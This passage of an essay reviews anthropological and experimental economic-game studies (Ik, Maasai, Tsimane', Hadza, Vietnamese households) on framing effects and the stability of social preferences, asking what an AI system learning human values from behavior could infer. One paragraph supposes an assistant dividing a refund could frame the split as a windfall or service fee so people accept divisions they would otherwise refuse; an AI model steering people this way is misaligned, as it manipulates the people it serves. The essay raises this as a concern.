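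Townsend and colleagues turned these two ideas into descriptions of a dictator game. They recruited 120 adults in 18 villages and gave each of them 2,000 shillings, about a day's wage, in twenty coins laid out on a clipboard. Thirty people played each of four versions:

- In the control version, players divided the money with an unnamed member of their community.
- In the needy-recipient version, that person was in need, "for example, they may be old and hungry".
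- In the spirit version, players first answered questions about whether the earth spirits trouble people who don't share and reward those who do.
- The combined version included both the questions and the needy recipient.

Players in the control version gave an average of 23 percent. Neither the needy recipient nor the spirits made a statistically significant difference alone, but players in the combined version gave significantly more than the control group. The published regression implies that the combined version added roughly 20 percentage points, which would put the average gift at about 43 percent. The two single descriptions would then have added only four or five points on average.

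Townsend and colleagues suspect that the two ideas reinforce each other, as they do in Ik life, but the experiment is too small to show this. With 30 players in each version, a real difference of ten points could easily go undetected, so each idea may have had a modest effect of its own, and the combined effect may be just the sum of the two.

The descriptions also differed in more than wording. Money from the needy-recipient versions went to real elderly people, and someone with steady values may want to give more to a hungry old woman than to a random neighbor. The spirit questions may have changed what players believed would happen if they gave little. Of the 60 people who answered them, 46 said the spirits cause trouble for those who don't share. A believer would expect the spirits to know about a choice that was hidden from the neighbors. Players who were asked about punishment for selfishness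 moments before choosing may also have inferred what the researcher hoped to see.

Townsend and colleagues also argue that the Ik are not outliers. They combined 17 earlier dictator game studies and calculated that a new population's average gift should fall between 19 and 52 percent. The control group's 23 percent is within that range, but nearly any population's average would be. The 23 percent is also lower than the average dictator gift in every population of the second project. The games therefore give only weak evidence that the Ik are as generous as other people. The fieldwork is much better evidence against Turnbull, because it records what people do with food when they have some.

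Nobody ran a dictator game with the Ik in 1966, so we can't compare their play before and after the famine. The Samburu, a milder example, gave significantly more in dictator games in 2003, after good rains, than in 2001, when they were just recovering from a severe drought, though different people played. A system that had learned the values of the Ik from their behavior in 1966 would have mistaken the effects of starvation for preferences. It would have needed to know how much food people had before it could learn anything about their values from how little they shared.

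### An ultimatum game as currency exchange

Most of these experiments changed a word or a sentence or two. Lightner, Barclay and Hagen (2017), in *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game*, suspected that such brief cues leave players too much room for their own interpretations, so they wrote detailed scenarios instead. They recruited players online, about two-thirds of them from the United States, to divide one dollar. Some played a standard ultimatum game. Others read that the money was a bonus gift to be split fairly. In the last two groups, one player was a customer exchanging currency at a bank and the other was the banker. The customer proposed the bank's fee in one group, and the banker proposed it in the other. Every group followed the rules of an ordinary ultimatum game.

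The main study, with 228 proposers and 244 responders after exclusions, had these results:

| Version | Mean offer | Standard deviation | Even splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | 42% | 22 points | 72% |
| Windfall to split fairly | 45% | 17 points | 85% |
| Customer offers the banker a fee | 19% | 24 points | 9% |
| Banker keeps a fee and offers the rest | 82% | 23 points | 16% |

Customers typically offered 10 cents, and bankers typically offered 90 cents. Lightner and colleagues had predicted both shifts, which they had already seen in a separate pilot study. Customers in the pilot offered 18 percent and bankers offered 69 percent, and the researchers then rewrote the instructions to make the roles clearer.

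They also predicted that the windfall version would bring offers closer together, reasoning that offers in the standard game vary partly because players imagine different situations. The spread was somewhat smaller, but the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps most Americans already treat a standard ultimatum game as a windfall to share, so the description added little to what they already assumed.

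The currency-exchange results are a serious problem for a single fairness parameter. In Barr and colleagues' model, the standard game's mean offer implies an α of about 6, and the customers' offer implies one of about 1.6. No α produces the bankers' offers of more than half, because nobody in the model offers that much.

Yet the bankers and customers may have had the same idea of fairness as everyone else. Asked afterwards what fee is fair in real life, the participants gave an average of about 8 percent. Around 70 percent of proposers in each role had made an offer within ten cents of their own answer. If the dollar belongs to the customer and the banker has provided a service, 90 cents for the customer is a fair division. (Since people answered after playing, some may have adjusted their answer to match what they had done.)

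The bank and the currency exchange were fictional, though. The researchers provided the dollar, and players could have ignored the story. Most went along with it, but the sum was small, and we don't know whether they would have done the same for a day's wage. Lightner and colleagues also excluded 39 percent of the people who had made offers, because they left early or failed attention checks. Many of those excluded from the standard and windfall games had offered nothing. Including everyone who was excluded changes the main comparisons little, but it would make offers in the standard game look less fair than they do in the table.

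### Labels and what players expect of each other

Short labels can have large effects in games where both players choose. According to Lightner and colleagues, a 2004 study by Varda Liberman and colleagues found that American students were more than twice as likely to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when it was called the "community game" as when it was called the "Wall Street game". In a prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each does better by defecting.

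The label may have made the students want to cooperate, or it may have made them expect the other player to cooperate. The economist Tore Ellingsen and colleagues tested this in *Social Framing Effects* (2012), comparing a "community game" with a "stock market game". They also found more cooperation under the community label when both players chose at the same time. But the difference vanished when only one player had a choice, or when one player moved after the other. If the label had made players want to cooperate, the difference should have remained in both cases. The label apparently changed what each player expected the other to do.

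Anna Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues followed this up with dictator games in *Do People Care About Social Context?* (2013) and found that the labels made no difference. A dictator doesn't need to guess what the other player will do, so a label can matter only by changing what the dictator wants.

These two studies are encouraging for inferring values from behavior. If a game's name changes only players' beliefs, a researcher can measure those beliefs and may find the same values under each name. But the studies tested only names, and a richer description can change much more. The Ik also played as dictators, and the combined description clearly affected them. Dictators also give less when the rules let them take money, which changes both what they can do and what people consider appropriate.

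The currency-exchange game falls between these cases, because a banker might offer 90 cents out of fairness or for fear that the customer would refuse a lower offer. Customers did refuse about a fifth of the offers above half, so the fear was reasonable. Running the same scenario as a dictator game would help separate the two motives.

### What players bring to an unnamed game

Players in an unframed game still have to decide what kind of situation they are in, and they use what they know, so the game is not a neutral baseline for measuring the effect of a frame. Some Samburu saw the stake as one player's property, while others saw it as shared. In Kamchatka, a man named Aleksandr said he would happily give away 2,000 rubles as well as 200, because the money was *chuzhie*, somebody else's. Gerkey's neighbor Anna did not believe that her choice would stay confidential, because "the players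 themselves would discuss it afterward," which they did.

The experimenter also supplies cues. Cronk notes that cash may make people think of buying and selling, and that a foreign researcher may also affect how they interpret the game. Every version of the game we have includes a currency and a person to explain it.

Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling studied these private interpretations in an online public goods game. According to Lightner and colleagues' summary, players gave 57 percent in a "teamwork game" and 41 percent in a "paying taxes game". According to the title of Eriksson and Strimling's 2014 article, players' spontaneous associations have similar effects to labels. If so, people in two countries could give different amounts in an unnamed game because people in one think of teamwork and people in the other think of taxes.

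Christophe Heintz, a cognitive scientist, argues in a comment on Gerkey's article that people everywhere may have the same inclinations and differ only in what they compare the game to. Yamagishi made a similar argument about the fifteen societies. This is a fair objection to any ranking of societies by generosity, including one that puts Kamchatka first with its 97 percent. It is less damaging to a modest claim about what people in a given place do with unexpected cash when an unknown neighbor is involved.

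But players do not always apply their strongest norm. Every man in Cronk's experiment knew about osotua, yet those who did not hear the word played much as investors do elsewhere. So a researcher who knows the local customs still can't assume which of them a player will apply.

### No stable value, or norms for each situation

One could conclude from all this that people have no stable values for the games to measure, and that players make up answers from whatever cues are at hand. Alternatively, people may hold steady norms for different kinds of situations, and they use the description to decide which norm applies. For example, someone may always split a windfall evenly, pay a small fee for a service and give an osotua partner what he needs. This person's offers would range from 10 to 90 percent without any change in their values.

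The currency-exchange study is the best evidence for situational norms, because Lightner and colleagues predicted the offers from ordinary bank fees before anyone played, and the offers reversed when the roles were reversed. Lesorogol's food game also supports situational norms.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Gerkey knew the villages well and still got the direction of the effect wrong. If everyone takes the same norm from a description, their choices should also become more alike. But offers in the currency-exchange versions varied about as much as in the standard game, and contributions in the named Kamchatka games varied more than in the unnamed one. Cronk and Wasielewski found that Americans changed their play after reading about osotua, which they had never heard of. Heintz takes this to show that a norm can guide people's choices in a game without being a value they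 hold.

The theory also risks explaining too much, because for nearly any result, researchers can find a norm that would have produced it. It is useful only if they name the norm and its consequences beforehand, as Lightner and colleagues did.

Situational norms seem the more likely explanation for the effects of rich, familiar descriptions, while a change produced by one unfamiliar word may have little to do with anyone's values. Neither conclusion is firm, because Cronk, Gerkey, Townsend and Lightner all gave different descriptions to different people. Their experiments show how groups differ, but not whether the same person would choose the same way twice under the same description.

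A better test would have the same people play several versions in random order and then play them again months later. For the Maasai, these could include an osotua game, a game about an ordinary debt (which they carefully distinguish from osotua) and a game without a name. The test would also include rewordings that change nothing a Maasai would care about. Other members of the community would state in advance what each situation requires. Researchers would pay players to predict one another's choices, and would record whom the players helped outside the game.

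If people hold situational norms, each person should make the same choices each time they play a version, even if their choices differ greatly between versions. Those choices should match what the others said beforehand and stay the same under the trivial rewordings. How people play the osotua version should also predict the help they give their real osotua partners. If people make up their answers, a player's choices should vary about as much within a version as between versions, and trivial changes to the wording should affect choices as much as meaningful ones.

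The stated norms alone would not be enough. Cronk notes that the same Maasai community says it prefers sons, but its caregivers favor daughters. He proposes that people are more likely to follow a norm when it helps them coordinate with others, as osotua does, than when each family can act on its own. This is a guess, but it could help decide which stated norms a system should give weight to.

A system that learned situational norms would need a reward function that takes both the situation and the money as inputs. Learning that function would take far more data than learning a single weight on fairness, and the data would help only if the system recognized a new situation correctly. The system would also often describe the choice to the people involved. An assistant dividing a refund between two people could call it a windfall or call part of it a service fee, and each person might then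 accept a split they would otherwise have refused. Lesorogol raises the same concern about human players, who may choose whichever interpretation leaves them with more money.

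## Repeated studies of the Tsimane' of Bolivia

If people hold steady values or norms, they should play a game similarly when researchers return a few years later. The Tsimane' are one of the few peoples with whom researchers have tested this. About 8,000 Tsimane' live in small villages in the Bolivian Amazon, where they farm, fish and hunt. They played dictator games in at least four studies between 2000 and about 2015. The mean gift was 32 percent of the stake in the first study and 6 percent in the last.

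### Four dictator games

| Year | Villages | Givers | Stake | Mean gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Cosincho | 24 | 20 bolivianos | 32% |
| 2002 | Cosincho | 38 | 20 bolivianos | 26% |
| About 2004 | Nine villages near San Borja | 211 | 20 bolivianos | 41% |
| About 2015 | Four villages three hours from town | 109 | 10 bolivianos, 10 packs of cookies or 10 fish hooks | 6% |

*Economic Games Among the Amazonian Tsimane*, by the anthropologist Michael Gurven (2004), describes the first game, played several days upstream from the market town of San Borja. *The Tsimane' Rarely Punish* (Gurven 2014) covers a return to the same village for the second fifteen-society project. *Culture sometimes matters* (Gurven, Zanolini and Schniter 2008) covers nine villages closer to town. In all three studies, 20 bolivianos was roughly a day's wage. The last row comes from *Money, Food, and Daily Life Objects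 Are Similarly Shared*, by the psychologist Piotr Sorokowski and colleagues.

The drop from 32 to 26 percent in Cosincho is small enough to be due to chance, but the spread of gifts changed a lot. Nobody gave 20 percent or less in 2000, but half of the players did two years later, and the share who gave at least 40 percent rose from 17 to 37 percent.

Twelve people were givers in both years. Eight gave less the second time, three gave more and one gave the same. Those who were more generous in 2000 were, if anything, slightly less generous than the others in 2002 (a correlation of about −0.25). With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.4, but strong consistency is unlikely. During the 2002 visit, however, people's dictator gifts and ultimatum offers had a correlation of 0.38. A researcher with data from only that visit could easily have mistaken consistency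 over a few days for a lasting trait.

### Why gifts fell to 6 percent

Sorokowski and colleagues suggest that Gurven's players gave more because they played several games in a row, some of which involved reciprocity. This can't explain the 32 percent, because the people of Cosincho played only the dictator game in 2000. Gurven had run the other games a year earlier, in different villages. In the next two studies, the dictator game came first, although players knew a second game would follow.

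They also point to the smaller stake. Gurven's players kept 13.6 bolivianos on average and theirs kept about 9, so the two groups look less different in cash. For this to explain the result, people would have to keep a roughly fixed sum before sharing. A man who wanted 14 bolivianos for himself would give away 6 out of 20 and nothing out of 10. That is possible, but nobody tested it by giving some players 10 bolivianos and others 20 in the same village.

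Their remaining suggestion is that fifteen years of growing trade had made households more self-sufficient and less inclined to share. Yet they also note that the Tsimane' gave less than Poles, which they consider consistent with the market hypothesis that more trade goes with more sharing. Both could be true if trade first lowers sharing and later raises it, but one low average is not evidence of that pattern.

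Other differences may matter just as much. In 2002 and in the nine villages, players had to answer test questions correctly before choosing, but Sorokowski and colleagues describe no such test. In Cosincho the coins lay in front of the giver, while in the nine villages they lay on a line between the two players' sides. Gurven and colleagues suspect that givers felt coins close to them were more their own.

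The choice of villages is a weaker explanation. A village called Campo Bello took part in both of the later studies, and its players gave an average of 36 percent in the earlier of the two. If it is the same place and supplied a quarter of Sorokowski's players, they gave at most 24 percent on average in the last study, even if everyone in the other three villages kept everything.

Greater privacy probably explains little of the fall. In the nine villages, the researchers followed the private game with a public one, after which they announced each giver's name and gift. The mean gift rose only from 41 to 45 percent. But a researcher watched the choices in both versions, and it is unclear whether a researcher did so in the last study.

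The data cannot show why the results differed because the stake, the villages, the researchers, the procedure and the year all changed together. Men gave more than women in 2000 and in the nine villages, but less in the last study. An AI system that learned from the nine villages would predict that the Tsimane' share about as much as people in Accra, while one that learned from the last study would predict that they share almost nothing.

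### Village norms and village moods

Gurven and colleagues studied nine villages because earlier games had shown large differences between Tsimane' communities. They found large differences again, with mean gifts ranging from 28 percent in Jerusalem to 51 percent in Chacal. A player's village accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in gifts. Age, sex, schooling, Spanish, trips to town, crop sales, the need for money and other traits together accounted for 7 percent.

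The researchers tested whether these differences reflected local norms by asking people what gift would be right and paying them for correctly guessing the most common gift. In six villages, recipients' guesses matched gifts in their own village better than gifts in most of the others. Views of the right gift varied even more than the gifts did, from 21 percent in Tacuaral, where only 13 people answered, to 63 percent in Chacal.

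People therefore had some idea of a local standard, but it did not fully explain what they gave. Villages still differed in their giving after the researchers accounted for what each giver considered right. Gifts within a village also varied as much in public as in private, whereas a firm rule should have made the public gifts more alike.

Gurven and colleagues suspect that some of the differences come from passing moods. The Tsimane' have few fixed rules for dividing things. When Gurven asked about the rules for various goods, people commonly answered that "you can give what you want". Four of the ten people interviewed after the 2002 dictator game said it reminded them of nothing in their lives. When people have no rule to apply, a recent quarrel or a good drinking party might change how a whole village feels about sharing. If so, one village could vary as much from year to year as villages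 vary from each other. This would fit what happened in Cosincho, but nobody measured moods, so for now "mood" is mostly a label for variation that the researchers could not explain.

Gurven also considers whether players were still learning the game. Two findings count against this: people who had played in 2000 gave no more or less in 2002 than newcomers did, and gifts became more varied. But Gurven also mentions a study by Ricardo Godoy and colleagues, who measured the patience of Tsimane' people every three months for a year and a half. Each person's answers in the first several rounds bore little relation to each other, then became more stable. A single dictator game may come too early to measure a settled preference.

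### A well, a feast and a lot of beer

In *Collective Action in Action*, the anthropologists Gurven and Winking compared how people played the 2002 games in Cosincho with what the same people did in daily life. They bought concrete for an abandoned village well and recorded who came to dig. Over a year they also watched households for three hours at a time, noting who ate whose food, who visited whom and who drank whose beer.

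| Activity | Correlation with dictator gift | Correlation with ultimatum offer | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days spent on the well | −0.21 | 0.14 | 18 |
| Share of own food eaten by people outside the immediate family | 0.29 | 0.57 | 14 |
| Time spent visiting | −0.07 | 0.08 | 34–35 |
| Number of companions from outside the immediate family | −0.09 | −0.21 | 34–35 |
| Serving beer to guests | 0.22 | 0.06 | 34–35 |
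| Drinking other people's beer | −0.33 | −0.19 | 34–35 |

Gurven and Winking published regressions for the four activities in the middle of the table, which shows the correlations these imply. People who shared more of their food made larger ultimatum offers, and those who often drank at other people's houses gave somewhat less in the dictator game. Neither result holds up once the researchers correct for the number of comparisons they made. In a second village, Fátima, helping with a communal feast had almost no correlation (0.09) with offers in the third-party punishment game.

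These samples are small. Gurven and Winking calculate that their 20 comparisons should have produced about 13 positive findings if the true correlations were 0.4, and about five if they were 0.2. They found two, so a moderate link between play and daily life is unlikely, but they could have missed a weak one.

The daily activities did not predict each other either, so this is not clearly a failure of the games. Of the 15 possible pairs of activities, only digging the well and serving beer had a statistically significant correlation. Each activity had its own drawbacks and benefits. For example, none of the 14 men who lived by the main river, too far away to make much use of the well, worked on it. A system built to infer a single weight on other people's welfare would have had trouble doing so in Cosincho, even with a year of observations of village life in place of the game results.

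Daily life can also mislead observers. In 1999 the people of Cachuela, another Tsimane' village, contributed less in a public goods game than people in four other villages. This surprised Gurven, because they visited each other, worked together and shared more than people in other villages did. Two years later the village broke up after a violent fight. The low contributions may have reflected distrust that everyday courtesy concealed, though such connections are easy to see in hindsight.

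In other societies too, people's behavior in games differs from their behavior in daily life. Among the Aché, as described earlier, players' generosity was unrelated to their food sharing, even when their choices were public. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner found that the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, who are known for sharing widely in daily life, did not carry those habits over into anonymous games.

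### Named campmates among the Agta

Games with named recipients have matched daily life more closely. For *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* (2016), Smith, Dyble and colleagues ran such a game with the Agta, who hunt and gather in the Philippines. Each player saw photos of themselves and up to ten campmates, and placed wooden tokens, each worth 125 grams of rice, on the photos of whoever should get the rice. There was one token too few for everyone pictured to get one. Players kept 63 percent of the rice on average, but camp averages ranged from 27 to 100 percent.

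In six camps, the researchers also asked households every evening who had given them food and who they had given food to. In three of these camps, households clearly tended to give to those who gave to them. Players in these three camps kept 68 percent of the rice, compared with 91 percent in the other three.

Smith and colleagues describe this as the first measured match between games and real cooperation in a small-scale society. The match is encouraging, but it is between camps, of which there were only six. They did not report whether a person who gave away more rice also gave away more food. The game also measured how much people gave, while the food records measured how mutual the giving was.

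The three camps with mutual sharing were also twice as large as the others and kept their members longer. Smith and colleagues think people share more when they expect to go on living together. In the eleven camps where they could measure turnover, players did give more where fewer people came and went. If they are right, an Agta man who moved to a less settled camp might soon share less, and a system that had treated his earlier gifts as a fixed trait would overestimate how much he would share.

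### Private wishes and social pressure

Pisor, Gervais and colleagues (2020), in *Preferences and constraints*, argue that a game can be useful even when it does not match daily life. In daily life, people cannot always do as they like, because relatives ask for money, neighbors gossip, and some people have nothing to spare. An anonymous game played with the researcher's money removes most of these constraints, so it can show what people would do if they were free to choose. Games with known partners are better for learning how people behave within their relationships.

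This argument is a good answer to critics who expected every game to imitate life. But it also makes it hard to show that a game has failed, because researchers can count a match with daily life as success and a mismatch as evidence of hidden wishes. To support the claim about hidden wishes, they would need to show that the same person expresses the same wish when playing in private again. The twelve people who played again in Cosincho showed no sign of this.

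Researchers can also separate the effect of knowing one's partner from the effect of social pressure, by showing players who will receive the money but keeping their choices confidential. Matthew Gervais did this in games on Yasawa in Fiji, using photos of people from the players' own community. Players wanted to help the "weak" and punish "moneyheads", and they were both more generous and more punitive than players in anonymous games. They were also two to three times as likely to connect the game with their daily lives. Much of what these players privately cared about concerned particular people, so an anonymous game would not have revealed it.

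The same may be true of the Tsimane'. When Anne Pisor and Gurven showed Tsimane' participants photos of strangers, the participants were 60 percent less likely to give a coin to someone from a group they thought had good access to markets. Many said they preferred to give to people in greater need. They can't act on that preference in a game with an anonymous recipient.

An AI system that acts for someone would need to decide whether to follow the choices they make in public or in private. Suppose a woman lends money to her cousins whenever they ask, but keeps everything when nobody will find out. A system that took her private choices as her real values might help her hide her money, while one that followed her public conduct would keep lending it. She may resent the obligation and want a way out, or she may believe cousins should help each other and be glad that their expectations keep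 her to it. Her choices would be the same in either case, so the system would have to ask her.

Researchers asked people in nine Tsimane' villages what size of gift was right. In Campo Bello, people gave 36 percent in private and 46 percent in public, and considered 43 percent right. On average, their public gifts were closer to their own standard than their private ones were. This suggests that a system inferring values from behavior should not assume that social pressure hides people's values, because it may help people live up to them. In Tacuaral, however, people gave 35 percent in both games and considered 21 percent right, so the system would have to choose between what people did and what they said was right.

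## The Hadza over six years and in a game that allows taking

Only twelve Tsimane' givers played in both years, too few to settle whether people's choices persist. *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation* (Smith, Larroucau and colleagues, 2018) provides a larger test. It describes a public goods game that the Hadza of northern Tanzania played in 2010, 2013, 2014 and 2016. Across 56 camps, 383 people played, 137 of them in at least two of the years. The lead author, Kristopher Smith, did not take part in the Agta study, which was by another Smith. The detailed results come from his *Hadza Hunter-Gatherers And The Evolution Of Human Cooperation* (2019).

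About 200 to 300 Hadza still get most of their food by hunting and gathering. They live in temporary camps of about 30 people, and anyone can move to another camp. On average, only 22 percent of a player's campmates in one round of the study lived with that player in the next, so players had mostly different campmates each time.

### Four straws of honey

Each player sat in the researchers' vehicle with four straws of honey and could keep them or put any number into a closed box. The researcher added three straws for each one in the box, and everyone in the camp who had played shared the total equally. In 2016 the camps had between 3 and 36 adults. With twelve players, each straw put in the box returned a third of a straw to the giver. With three players it would have returned one and a third, so even a selfish person would have given everything. Players gave 56 percent of their honey on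 average.

In every year, people in the same camp gave similar amounts. To check whether this was chance, the researchers shuffled the contributions among camps 1,000 times. The real camps differed from each other more than the shuffled camps did in nearly all of the shuffles. Differences between camps accounted for 24 to 39 percent of the variation in contributions each year. These percentages overstate how alike campmates were, because the averages of small groups differ even when the groups are random. In a gambling task from 2013, chance alone could have made differences between camps account for as much as 26 percent of the variation.

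A player's own past contributions did not predict their later ones. The table gives the estimated change in a contribution, in straws, for each additional straw in the first column. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| One more straw in | Change in contribution | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own previous contribution | 0.00 | −0.18 to 0.18 |
| The player's previous contribution relative to the camp's average (predicting the same in the next round) | 0.01 | −0.19 to 0.21 |
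| Current campmates' average contribution | 0.55 | 0.25 to 0.85 |
| Current campmates' average, allowing for age, sex, marriage, children and market exposure | 0.36 | 0.04 to 0.68 |

People who had put all four straws in the box were no more likely to be generous in the next round than people who had kept all four. An AI system would have predicted a woman's contribution in 2014 better from how her new campmates played than from how she had played in 2013.

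### Noise, and who played again

An unreliable measure can produce a weak correlation between years even if people's dispositions don't change. Limiting players to five options, in whole straws, adds a typical rounding error of about 0.3 of a straw, too little to hide a strong disposition. Hunger or a quarrel that morning could also make a single decision unreliable. Nobody had the same people play twice within a week, so we don't know how unreliable single decisions were. If choices a few days apart had a correlation of 0.5, a fixed disposition would have produced about the same correlation over the years, and the data rule that out. If the short-term correlation were only 0.15, the data could not rule out a fixed disposition, but a researcher could then learn very little about anyone from one game.

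The comparison over time uses 143 observations, from 46 people who played in both 2010 and 2013, 57 who played in both 2013 and 2014, and 40 who played in both 2014 and 2016. The researchers found each camp by asking for directions at the previous one, so they probably missed people in remote places and people who had given up foraging. Those people may have been either more or less consistent in their play than the people who played again.

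A separate task also suggests that individual Hadza are not reliably generous. Smith asked 94 Hadza to rank photographs of their campmates. They agreed fairly well on who hunted best and who worked hardest, but not on who was generous or honest. Two refused to rank honesty because, they said, everyone in their camp was a liar. If some people were reliably generous, their campmates should have noticed and agreed on who they were. However, a man may share freely with one household and avoid another, so people who ranked him differently could each be accurately describing how he treated them.

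The Hadza could have lasting values even if the correlation is zero. A retest correlation measures whether the people who give more than others in one test also do so in the next. If everyone held the same value equally firmly, the remaining differences would be noise and the correlation would be zero. Perhaps nearly all Hadza follow a rule such as "give about what the people around me give". Their contributions would then change when their campmates changed, even though the rule stayed the same.

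### Why campmates gave alike

Smith's results fit a rule of that kind but don't establish it. Generous people might instead have moved in together, for example. Smith tested this with more than 18,000 pairs of people and found that those who had given similar amounts were no more likely to share a camp in a later round. Players who gave more also kept, if anything, slightly fewer of their old campmates.

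Shared circumstances are harder to exclude. In the 2013 gambling task, players could bet honey on a fifty-fifty chance of doubling it, and campmates made similar bets as well as similar gifts. Smith suggests that some camps may have been having a better day than others. Contributions still clustered by camp after adjusting for gambling, but only just. Gurven similarly suspected that people in a Tsimane' village can share a mood, but nobody measured mood in either study.

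In all four years, Hadza campmates resembled each other in how much they gave. This only partly supports the conclusion that stability lies in the group and not in the person, because no camp lasted long enough to test whether it kept its level of giving, and the general level changed. Among people who played in consecutive rounds, contributions were about one straw higher in 2016 than in 2013 after allowing for age, family, market exposure and camp size. A different researcher supervised the 2016 games, and people played throughout the visit instead of on its last day, so the rise may not reflect any change in the Hadza.

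### Students, villagers and households elsewhere

Several studies outside small foraging societies have found that individuals behave more consistently. Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok (2012), in *Temporal stability and psychological foundations of cooperation preferences*, had students at a European university play a public goods game three times over five months. Each student made an ordinary contribution and also filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three players. The table separates what people want to do from what they expect of others.

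At each session, 56 to 60 percent of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and 19 to 25 percent were free riders, who gave nothing whatever others gave. Half of the 68 students who came to all three sessions stayed the same type throughout. If types had been random, about 22 percent would have stayed the same.

A student's past type helped predict their later type, within limits. Guessing that each student would have the same type in the third session as in the second was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for guessing "conditional cooperator" for everyone. Predictions from a ten-item personality questionnaire were nearly as accurate, at 66 percent. The students knew from the start that they would face the same task three times, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

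The natural next experiment would be to use the same table with the Hadza. Researchers could ask each player how many straws they would give if their campmates gave an average of one, two or three, then ask again a few years later. If players gave the same answers both times, that would show that they follow a stable rule even though their contributions change.

*Social preferences are stable over long periods of time* (Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Nam, 2012) followed about 200 households in a hamlet in Vietnam's Mekong delta for six years. In 2005 the hamlet council collected donations for a bridge, and delegates showed each household what others had given. In 2009 each household received 400,000 dong, about a fifth of a month's income, and decided privately how much to put toward a better bridge. In 2010 the council asked for labor to connect it to the road. In 2011 the researchers ran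 a public goods game unrelated to the bridge. The correlations between contributions were as follows.

| | 2005 donation | 2009 private gift | 2010 labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 private gift | 0.28 | | |
| 2010 labor | 0.37 | 0.22 | |
| 2011 game | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

Carlsson and colleagues conclude that social preferences are quite constant, and they have a good answer to the objection that the correlations are small. Suppose half of a population is altruistic and gives to any charity with a 20 percent chance, while the other half never gives. The correlation between gifts to two charities is then only 0.11, because an altruist who gives once will usually not give the next time. Correlations can therefore be low even when people's preferences are perfectly stable. Such correlations are still of little use for predicting a particular household's next gift, since a correlation of 0.20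 accounts for 4 percent of the variation.

The highest figure, 0.37, compares a household's behavior on two occasions when neighbors or officials could see it. Carlsson and colleagues suspect that this stability partly reflects sensitivity to social pressure. Households contributed money one time and labor the other, five years apart, but neither difference weakened the link much. Unlike the Hadza, the villagers also stayed in one place among the same neighbors, which may have kept their behavior steady.

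The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. With 196 households, the 95 percent range for the six-year correlation of 0.20 runs from about 0.06 to 0.33. This range overlaps the Hadza range, and a true correlation of 0.15 would fall within both.

In rural Paraguay, the apparent stability of social preferences depended on how researchers measured them. Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, compared choices and survey answers from the same households between 2002 and 2010. Answers to survey questions about social preferences were quite stable. Choices in games were only weakly related over time, and the data were too noisy for a precise estimate. Lost income, theft and illness did not explain the changes, apart from some sign that households with health problems gave less.

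Chuang and Schechter suspect that the games were too complicated for people with a median of five years of schooling. They may well be right, and if so, games would be a poor way to learn the values of people whom surveys and internet data already cover badly. But stable answers aren't necessarily better evidence, since a man can describe himself as generous every year without being so.

Their review lists few earlier retests of social preferences. Correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.69, with the highest from 22 German students who played a trust game twice, a year apart. They also warn that researchers who find no consistency may not publish their results, so the published correlations are probably too high on average.

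Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, grouped people by their concern for others and found three types that were stable over time, none of them purely selfish. In an earlier version of the paper, Bruhin and colleagues (2016) report that knowing a person's type substantially improved predictions in other games, and that a separate estimate for each person added little or nothing. A system with limited data might therefore do better to sort people into a few types than to fit a fairness parameter to each. *Extending the cooperative phenotype* (2017) also found that people who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, in a sample of more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. Stability over time was similar in the Norwegian and American samples.

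Individuals were consistent across tests among students, in some large samples from rich countries and, more weakly, among settled Vietnamese households. The Hadza and the twelve Tsimane' showed no such consistency, and players in Paraguay showed very little. Longer gaps between tests could explain some of this difference, but not the Vietnamese result. Smith also points out that laboratory players usually meet the same kind of anonymous group each time, while the Hadza played with different people whom they knew well. The Hadza may have chosen differently because their partners had changed, rather than because they were fickle.

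### Eight tokens and four

The Hadza share food widely, but in the dictator game in the second fifteen-society project, they gave an anonymous campmate only about a quarter of the money. One possible reason is that the game allows only giving, while much of the food sharing in a Hadza camp happens because somebody asks.

In *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025) designed a game that allows both giving and taking. The sample was 117 adults at 11 camps in 2019, according to Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*. Each player saw a photograph of themselves and a face-down photograph of an unnamed campmate. A coin flip decided who started with eight tokens and who started with four. The player could then move tokens in either direction or leave them alone, and the researchers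 later exchanged the tokens for dried banana chips.

Of the players who started with more tokens, 41 percent gave some away and 30 percent took still more. Of those who started with fewer, 59 percent took tokens, often more than they needed to make the shares equal. The most common choice, made about 21 percent of the time, was to take everything. That figure, which comes from the university, doesn't support Smith's statement to Spokane Public Radio's *Are people wired to be greedy or generous?* (2026) that "most people" took everything. The published percentages are consistent with 66 players starting ahead and 51 starting behind, and they imply that about nine of the 51 gave tokens to a campmate who already had more.

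In both versions players divided the same twelve tokens and could choose any split, so a person who cares only about the final shares should choose the same split from either starting allocation. This holds for Barr and colleagues' model and for models in which people mind being behind more than being ahead.

The final divisions test this better than the percentages for giving and taking, which are not enough on their own because a player who wants six tokens each must give two when starting with eight and take two when starting with four. Players who started behind reached an equal split much more often than players who started ahead, who rarely did. Interviewed by Dolan (2026) in *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers*, Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes calls this a strong framing effect.

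Many players seem to have treated tokens on their own photograph as theirs to keep and a campmate's surplus as open to claims. A single weight on equality cannot express this view about who may claim what from whom. Each person apparently played from only one starting position, so we can't tell how many individuals held both parts of the view.

### How demands produce equal shares

Anthropologists call the everyday version demand sharing. Someone with less asks for a share, often bluntly, and someone with more finds it hard to refuse. In Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026), Stibbard-Hawkes describes people arguing, demanding shares and insulting those who have too much.

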